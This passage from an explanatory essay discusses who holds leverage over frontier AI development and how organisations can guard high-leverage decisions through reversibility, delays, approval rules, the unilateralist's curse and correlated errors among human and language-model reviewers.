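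Chip suppliers have little effect on a model due in six months, since its developer will train it on chips that are already running. They matter much more over three years. Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient in developing frontier models. But new chips take a long time to install. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* predicts that most units of a system Nvidia has announced for 2027 will not be installed until 2029. Suppliers can also be replaced, since Google designs its own chips and Anthropic uses them. The US government may have more leverage over computing power than any supplier, since it can restrict exports by all American suppliers.

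### Should one person control a laboratory?

If one person can halt a laboratory's work, the laboratory can stop on the day something looks wrong. A board that takes six weeks to agree has used as much time as Anthropic's whole delay. Giving one person this power also makes it clear whom to hold responsible. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A public promise like that is easier to enforce against one named person than against a committee whose members can blame each other.

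Against this, thezvi sees no explanation of why Amodei is confident that he would notice if safe development had become impossible, and would then stop. One person's mistakes also go uncorrected. Suppose five directors each estimate how long a delay is necessary, and a typical error is ten weeks. If their errors are independent, the average of the five estimates is typically wrong by 10/√5, or about 4.5 weeks. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because all five rely on the chief executive's briefing, the figure is

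√(100 × (0.5 + 0.5/5)) ≈ 7.7 weeks.

A board therefore reduces the variance, but by much less when its members share one source of information. The greater variance under a single head can occasionally help, since that person might be far more cautious than any board would be. But nobody can count on this, and the next head might be far less cautious.

Misuse is a more serious objection, because a person who can halt a powerful system alone may also be able to use it alone. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports Altman's warning on 14 September that AI could go very badly if power became concentrated in a single person or company. The risk of misuse is a reason to treat the two powers differently, for example by letting one person stop a model but requiring several to deploy it.

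OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that competition between companies helps to prevent such a concentration. That is plausible, but competition also reduces a careful company's ability to slow development. In the earlier example, A could delay the first deployment by eight months by stopping if B did not exist, but by only 0.9 months with B in the race. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now ask for rules that would bind every developer, so that developers could slow down without falling behind and without any one of them dominating the others.

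### How the answer changes

This table compares bodies with one another and counts everything that each could do.

| Outcome | Time span | Likely top candidate | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic starts its next pretraining run | Two months | Anthropic | Who inside Anthropic really decides |
| A company somewhere deploys the stronger model | Six months | US government | How soon a Chinese developer could follow |
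| A company in the United States deploys it | Two years | US government | Whether courts or Congress would overrule the president |
| A company somewhere deploys it | Three years | US government, through its companies and chip exports | How well Chinese developers would do without American chips or models to learn from |
| A company deploys a dangerous model without adequate safeguards | Two years | The least careful developer able to build one | Which developer that is |

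The US government ranks first in three of the five rows because the table includes options it may never use. A forecast for the next six months should count only the options it might realistically use, and the accord suggests that the government does not intend to slow anyone down. On that basis, the company with the largest lead probably ranks first.

The evidence can't show which company that is. Published scores cover released models, but companies may have stronger unreleased ones, so Amodei and Altman may each have only half of the information needed to compare them. Nobody yet knows whether Anthropic's delay has made OpenAI or Google more likely to slow down or to speed up. Their next release dates will help a little, but outsiders don't know when they had planned to release those models. The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI could find out by recording each company's planned dates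 now and comparing them later with the actual ones.

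## Choosing safeguards for high-leverage decisions

An organisation that has found its high-leverage decisions can make them safer by guarding against bad choices or by reducing the decisions' leverage, so that a bad choice does less harm.

For example, a hospital technician can delete all the patient records. Each year there is a 1% chance that she does so, by mistake or because someone has tricked her. The loss would be £10 million, so the expected loss is £100,000 a year. Requiring a second signature, from a colleague who catches nine out of ten bad deletions, would cut the expected loss to £10,000 a year. Keeping a backup that limits the damage to £200,000 would instead cut it to £2,000.

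The colleague has to recognise a bad deletion to stop it, but the backup works even if a fraudster has fooled both of them or the deletion happens for a reason nobody foresaw. It therefore makes sense to reduce leverage first, where possible, and then guard what remains.

### Delay, reversibility and fewer options

A delay helps if somebody examines the decision during the wait and has the power to cancel it. Suppose a bad order takes effect after 14 days, and each day there is a 10% chance that someone notices and cancels it. The chance that the order takes effect is 0.9¹⁴, or about 23%, so the delay removes about three quarters of the leverage.

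Delay can't serve as a safeguard when a decision has to be made within minutes. According to a Hudson Institute report on nuclear decision-making, the United States and Russia keep forces they could launch before an incoming attack lands, so a false alarm might trigger a launch. Asking officers to think for longer would defeat the purpose of these forces. But a country whose missiles can survive an attack can wait for proof of one, so changing the equipment years in advance may give decision-makers more time.

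Decisions can be reversed when their effects stay where somebody can reach them, as with records, money held in a separate account, or software released to a few users first, but not when the effects spread by themselves. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, retell the story of Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 and reportedly said that "a few rabbits could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Since people can be this wrong about what they will be able to undo, an organisation should practise the reversal before relying on it. Even a reversible mistake takes effort to undo, and it may do its damage before anyone notices.

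Removing an option is the most complete safeguard, and it is suitable when nobody needs that option. If a clerk never has a good reason to pay out more than £5,000, a limit at that amount won't interfere with the clerk's work. However, whoever can raise the limit now has the leverage that the clerk lost. An option that looks dangerous, such as shutting down a chemical plant, may also be the best one in an emergency.

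Some decisions allow none of these remedies. Publishing a secret is instant and permanent, and an organisation that exists to publish cannot give up the option. It still has to decide who must agree before it publishes a secret.

### Who has to approve

Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz's *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) compares two ways of organising approval when everyone who judges projects sometimes accepts bad ones and rejects good ones. In a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a *polyarchy*, several people can each approve projects independently, so one person may approve a project that another has rejected.

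Suppose two reviewers each pass 10% of harmful actions and block 20% of good ones, and their errors are independent. If both must approve, only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of harmful actions get through, but 1 − 0.8² = 36% of good ones are blocked, because either reviewer can block them. If one approval is enough, 1 − 0.9² = 19% of harmful actions get through and 0.2² = 4% of good ones are blocked. The table adds two rules for three reviewers and shows what happens if an attacker who wants a harmful action approved controls one reviewer.

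| Rule | Harmful actions approved | Good actions blocked | Harmful actions approved if an attacker controls one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 10% | 20% | 100% |
| Both of two must approve | 1% | 36% | 10% |
| Either of two may approve | 19% | 4% | 100% |
| Two of three must approve | 2.8% | 10.4% | 19% |
| All three must approve | 0.1% | 48.8% | 1% |

The right rule depends on how common harmful actions are and how much they cost. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposals are harmful. Compared with using a single reviewer, requiring both reviewers to approve stops another 4.5 harmful actions but blocks another 152 good ones. This is worthwhile if a harmful action costs more than about 34 times what a good one brings in (152 / 4.5). Below that figure, letting either reviewer approve is better. A single reviewer is the best of the three choices only if the second review is too expensive.

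The rules also differ in how much reviewing they require. The second reviewer has to look at the 765 proposals that the first one passed if both must approve, but only the 235 that the first one rejected if either may approve. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) includes the cost of reviewing when it works out the best size for a committee and how many of its members should have to agree.

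Requiring two of three reviewers to approve an action makes it less likely than with a single reviewer that a harmful action is approved or a good one blocked, and no reviewer can guarantee either error alone. This seems a sensible default where three competent reviewers are available. Where one mistake would be catastrophic, as with a missile launch, it is worth requiring everyone's consent, even though this wrongly blocks many more actions.

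If a pause is cheap and easily reversed, the costs also favour letting any one person order it while requiring several to restart.

### The unilateralist's curse

Often nobody has chosen the rule. Several people simply happen to be able to do the same thing, and it happens if any one of them goes ahead. Bostrom and colleagues call the result the *unilateralist's curse*. If the action is harmful, and each of N people independently has a chance p of judging it beneficial, the chance that at least one of them acts is

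P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If five people each misjudge independently with probability 0.1, the probability that at least one misjudges is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. This can happen even when all five are careful, unselfish and unbiased, because the most optimistic of them decides for everybody. Similarly, the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the hydrogen bomb. They think only four governments knew its mechanism until the late 1970s, and each had decided not to reveal it. Staff at the magazine The Progressive then worked it out and published it, because they believed that secrecy kept the public out of nuclear policy. One magazine was able to make the mechanism public, no matter how many others had decided to keep it secret. Bostrom and colleagues do not claim to know whether publication did more harm than good.

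Vetoes produce the same problem in reverse, because the most pessimistic party decides. If a good treaty needs five governments to ratify it and each has an independent 0.1 chance of wrongly refusing, it fails 41% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy:

- *Sharing information.* The people who could act discuss the evidence first. This is the obvious first step, but they may not know who the others are, and they may still disagree afterwards. If the dispute is about whether to reveal a secret, discussing it may reveal it.
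- *Adjusting one's own judgement.* Each person asks what the action is probably worth given that everyone else has decided against it, and acts only if the benefit looks large.
- *Deferring in action.* People keep their own opinions but follow a law, a vote or an appointed decision-maker. Bostrom and colleagues summarise this as "comply in action, defy in thought."

The second remedy requires no communication and can have a large effect. In the model, estimates of an action's value have a standard error of 1, and the true values of possible actions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If four people can act, each should do so only when their estimate is above 1, rather than above 0. For an action whose true value is −1, this lowers the chance that somebody goes ahead from about 50% to 9%. For an action worth +1, the chance falls only from almost 100% to 94%, because any of the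 four may still recognize that it is a good idea. But if one of the four ignores the rule, the chance that someone takes the harmful action rises from 9% to 21%.

Deferring can work even better. If the five people who each misjudge with probability 0.1 agree to let one of them, chosen arbitrarily, decide for the group, the chance of error falls from 41% to 10%. If they hold a majority vote, it falls to 0.9%. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research that combined DNA from different organisms so that they could discuss its safety together. The pause lasted until February 1975, when participants at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines.

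### Objections to deferring

A rule against acting alone would have stopped some people we now admire. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues raise this case and concede that, judging by history, it is far from clear that their principle would have done more good than harm. They reply that people may remember successful rebels better than failed ones, and that the vote could include outsiders as well as the officials who had access.

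The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that loyalty, fear of punishment and the wish to fit in already make people too reluctant to act alone, so giving them another reason to conform would slow progress. It lists Stanislav Petrov among those whose independent action did great good, although it is doubtful how much depended on him. One reader adds that Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues had taken part in what the Pentagon Papers exposed. The mathematics of the curse assumes that everyone is trying to serve the common good, but these colleagues may have stayed silent out of self-interest.

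Another reader points out that a majority may have taken its opinion from a single source. If 90% of a population believes whatever one guru says, their agreement reflects only one judgement and is weaker evidence than agreement among a few people who think independently. So a group should encourage its members to disagree in discussion, even if it expects them to accept the result.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the mathematics of the curse but doubts that the curse matters everywhere. A researcher who finds a promising drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on to later stages of testing, which exist to catch such dangers. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, where society has had no chance to build such checks. In the 1920s, for example, governments had no effective way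 to catch the harm from leaded petrol.

Armstrong's condition seems right. Someone who can act alone should ask whether anybody will be able to correct a mistake afterwards. If so, acting on one's own judgement is often reasonable. If not, and several equally informed people have declined to do the same thing, their refusal is strong evidence against it, provided they had nothing to gain from refusing.

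It is harder to say who should vote. Limiting the vote to those who can act excludes people who never acquired the means because they thought the action dangerous, as well as everyone else it would affect. A government that intends to act whatever the result also has a weak claim to a vote that binds the others.

### When more reviewers add little

The 1% error for two reviewers depends on their making mistakes independently. Suppose half of each reviewer's 10% error comes from a shared cause, such as a forged document that both of them read. In 5% of harmful cases, the forgery fools both. In the remaining 95%, each errs separately with a probability of about 5.3%. The chance that both miss a harmful action is

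0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053,

or about 5%. A third reviewer who reads the same document reduces this only to 5.01%. If the reviewers wrongly block good actions independently, the third one also raises the share of good actions blocked from 36% to 49%. The organisation would be paying more for almost no extra safety, and it would gain much more from a reviewer who checks the document with whoever issued it.

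An organisation can test whether two reviewers' errors share a cause by planting cases with known answers. Of 200 harmful test cases, about two should get past both reviewers if their errors are independent, and about ten or eleven if half of the error is shared.

Reviewers can also make one another worse. In 2004 the political scientist Scott Sagan published *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, on the many calls after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. He argued that more guards could make the facilities less secure, for three reasons:

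1. *Common-mode error.* One fault can defeat several safeguards at once, and an extra safeguard can bring in a new fault. For example, if each guard has a 1% chance of secretly helping an attacker, and one such guard is enough, the danger rises from 5% with five guards to 18% with twenty.
2. *Social shirking.* Each guard makes less effort because others are on duty.
3. *Overcompensation.* People who feel safer take more risks, which uses up the extra protection.

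Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system and found support for two of the three. A simulation can show that adding guards may backfire, but not how often this happens at real sites.

A little shirking is enough to cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. Suppose one careful reviewer working alone passes 10% of harmful actions. If having a colleague makes both reviewers careless enough to pass more than 32% each, the pair will pass more than 0.32 × 0.32, or about 10%, and do worse than the one careful reviewer.

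### Language models as reviewers

Organisations may use language models from several companies to check work so that the models catch one another's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture did this much more often. More accurate models also tended to agree more when both were wrong, so upgrading every reviewer to the best available model may make the reviewers less independent.

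A test on Colombian law shows how strong this effect can be. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. If there had been three wrong answers and they had chosen among them at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. (Someone who did not already know which model was best could not have relied on getting the higher figure.)

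The majority answer was wrong on 15.7% of the questions, and all 15 models were wrong on 1.6%, so in about nine out of ten of the majority's mistakes, at least one model had the right answer. Disagreement among models could therefore be a useful signal that a person should look at the case. How useful this signal is depends on how often the models also disagree when the majority is right.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the models GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Averaging equally accurate forecasts helps less when their errors are correlated, as with the five directors who relied on one briefing. At a correlation of 0.77, averaging three forecasts reduces the typical error by only 8%, compared with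 32% at a correlation of 0.2. The comparison with people is rough because the human figures come from other research. Some of the correlation must also come from surprises nobody could have foreseen, which make every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

Two models may give the same wrong answer because they reason in similar ways or because the question has an especially tempting wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for the second possibility on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Each model answers every question five times, which gives 25 comparisons per question for each pair of models. The study counts how often both models give the same wrong answer and compares that with the rate expected from the other models' errors on the same question. Models that share wrong answers much more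 often than expected are a poor choice for checking each other's work.

### How being pivotal changes conduct

These calculations treat each person's error rate as fixed, but people may behave differently when they think that the outcome doesn't depend on them. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested this with real consequences. Participants could take €10 and have a mouse killed, or take nothing and let it live. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have died, so the experiment saved some of them. Participants learned this only afterwards.)

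When people decided alone, 46.0% chose to take money in exchange for the death of a mouse. Others decided simultaneously in groups of eight, where all eight mice died if at least one member took the money, and 58.6% took it. Each person's choice in a group could affect eight mice, but each could also reason that somebody else would probably take the money anyway. Someone who would give up €30 to save the mice should refuse the money if she is certain that her choice will decide whether they die, but take it if she thinks the chance of that is below a third.

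Every mouse in the group condition died, mostly because of the decision rule, which spared the mice only if all eight members refused. If members had behaved as people did alone, the chance of that would have been 0.54⁸, or 0.7%, so the change in their behaviour raised the death rate only slightly. If the mice had died only when all eight agreed, members behaving as people did alone would have killed them about 0.2% of the time (0.46⁸), and any one member could have saved them by refusing.

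Falk and colleagues repeated the experiment with a choice between keeping €10 and giving €15 to a charity for children with cancer. Of the people deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money. In groups of eight, where one member keeping the money was enough to cancel the whole €120 donation, 58.3% kept it. After learning what had happened, participants unexpectedly had to choose again. The share keeping the money rose by 12.5 percentage points in the groups and hardly changed among people deciding alone.

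In a third version, the eight decided in turn and could see the earlier choices. Overall, 72.1% kept the money. Those who went first behaved much like people deciding alone (43.3%), but once somebody had destroyed the donation, nearly everyone after them kept the money. In an approval process, the first person to approve something without careful review may have a similar effect on the people who sign later.

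Not everybody responds to being pivotal. In the mouse experiment, 17.9% of participants who thought they had no chance of being pivotal still refused the money. An organisation that spreads a decision over many people may come to depend on such a minority.

### Who gets the blame

People who are pivotal may also expect more blame. In *Pivotality and Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Voting*, Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy (2014) put 144 participants in groups of six. Three members of each group voted in turn on whether to split 30 points equally or to take nine each and leave the other three members one each. One of the non-voters could then give up a point to take up to seven points from the voters.

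| Voter, when the unequal division won | Average punishment (points) |
|---|---|
| Cast the deciding vote for it | 2.12 |
| Voted for it earlier, when the result was still open | 1.72 |
| Voted for it after the result was settled | 0.86 |
| Voted against it | 0.15 |

The pivotal voters lost the most, but the difference between the first two rows is only 0.4 points, and it was clear only when the pivotal voter voted last. The unkindness of the vote explained about twice as much of the variation in punishment as being pivotal did. A later thesis, *An Experimental Study on Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Decision-Making*, could not reproduce the extra punishment for pivotal voters and found that unkindness determined punishment instead. People clearly punish choices they resent, but it is uncertain how much more they punish someone for casting the deciding vote.

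Some voters tried to avoid casting the deciding vote. Of the 43 who always chose the unequal division when they voted last and their vote was decisive, nine voted against it when they voted second and could have settled the matter, which left the decision to the third voter. Second voters who did this could expect 7.75 points instead of 7.10. Similarly, an official in an organisation might be able to settle a question but refer it upwards or wait for a colleague to act. The decision then moves to someone who may know less about it.

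### Whether to tell the person

Telling an official that she holds the decisive position may make her take more care. In the experiments by Falk and colleagues, people who thought they were more likely to be pivotal were much less likely to take the money. This is a correlation, and some may have adjusted their beliefs to excuse their choice. But uninvolved observers gave similar estimates, so self-deception probably doesn't explain most of the correlation.

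The same experiments suggest caution about telling everybody else how likely they are to be pivotal. Participants greatly overestimated this chance, which was practically zero in the simultaneous charity groups, and the mistake made them behave better. When the first round showed them that the donation had failed anyway, more of them became selfish. An organisation shouldn't lie to its reviewers about how much they matter, but it can avoid telling them that a colleague will check everything after them. It can also give each reviewer something that nobody else checks.

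The main argument against disclosure is that other people may find out who has the leverage. *Learning and Communication Towards Unanimous Consent* (2024) analyses a persuader who wants a group to approve a project unanimously and can choose which test to run on it. The problem is the same as persuading only the most reluctant member. A persuader who knows who that is can choose evidence, favours or threats to suit that person. Under a unanimity rule, that person would have been Cole, the least willing of the three officers.

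Keeping the decisive official's identity secret protects them because an attacker has to approach more people. If any of ten officials might hold the decisive position, and each independently has a 20% chance of reporting an attempted bribe, the chance that an attacker can approach all ten without being reported is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. An attacker who knows which official to bribe has to approach only one, and has an 80% chance of not being reported.

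Telling decision-makers that they have high leverage also risks making them self-important. People who went first in the charity experiment put their chance of being pivotal at 31% on average, but the actual chance was about 12% for those who gave up the money. An official who hears that the future depends on her may become slower to ask for advice, or more willing to break a rule that she thinks prevents her from saving everyone. This danger is plausible, but the experiments did not test it.

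It seems best to tell the decision-maker privately, describing her task rather than her importance. "Yours is the last check before the valve opens, and you can stop it without giving a reason" would be enough. She should also have a way to call for help, report threats and delay the decision without justifying the delay to the person pressing her. Without these, telling her would add to the pressure on her and do little for safety. For example, a working radio link to Moscow might have helped everyone on Vasili Arkhipov's submarine, while telling him that his decision was historically important would have done little for him.

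### A checklist for choosing safeguards

The order matters because the early steps reduce the harm a later failure can do. Any step can fail without causing an accident that would reveal the failure, so the table gives a warning sign for each.

| Step | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|
| 1. Remove options that nobody needs. | Staff share passwords or split payments to get round the limit, or someone grants exceptions every week. |
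| 2. Make the effects reversible. | Nobody has practised the reversal, or the last practice took longer than the harm would take to spread. |
| 3. Add a delay, and name someone to examine the decision during it. | Most decisions go through as "urgent", or no one ever cancels the bad test orders that the organisation plants. |
| 4. Choose the approval rule by comparing the cost of a harmful action with the cost of blocking a good one. | One person can push through what colleagues have rejected, or good proposals wait so long that people stop submitting them. |
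| 5. Find everyone else who could take the same action alone, and agree on a rule with them. | Someone whose request was refused finds another person or department willing to do it. |
| 6. Give reviewers different sources of information. | Planted errors get past two reviewers much more often than their separate error rates would predict. |
| 7. Make each reviewer answerable for a part that nobody else checks. | Reviewers catch fewer planted errors in pairs than each does alone, or later signatures follow the first within seconds. |
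| 8. Tell the holder privately, and provide a way to get help and to delay. | Outsiders start to approach her, or she passes on decisions that she used to make or stops consulting anyone. |
| 9. Calculate the leverage again after every change of rule, staff or equipment. | The person who grants emergency exceptions appears on nobody's list. |
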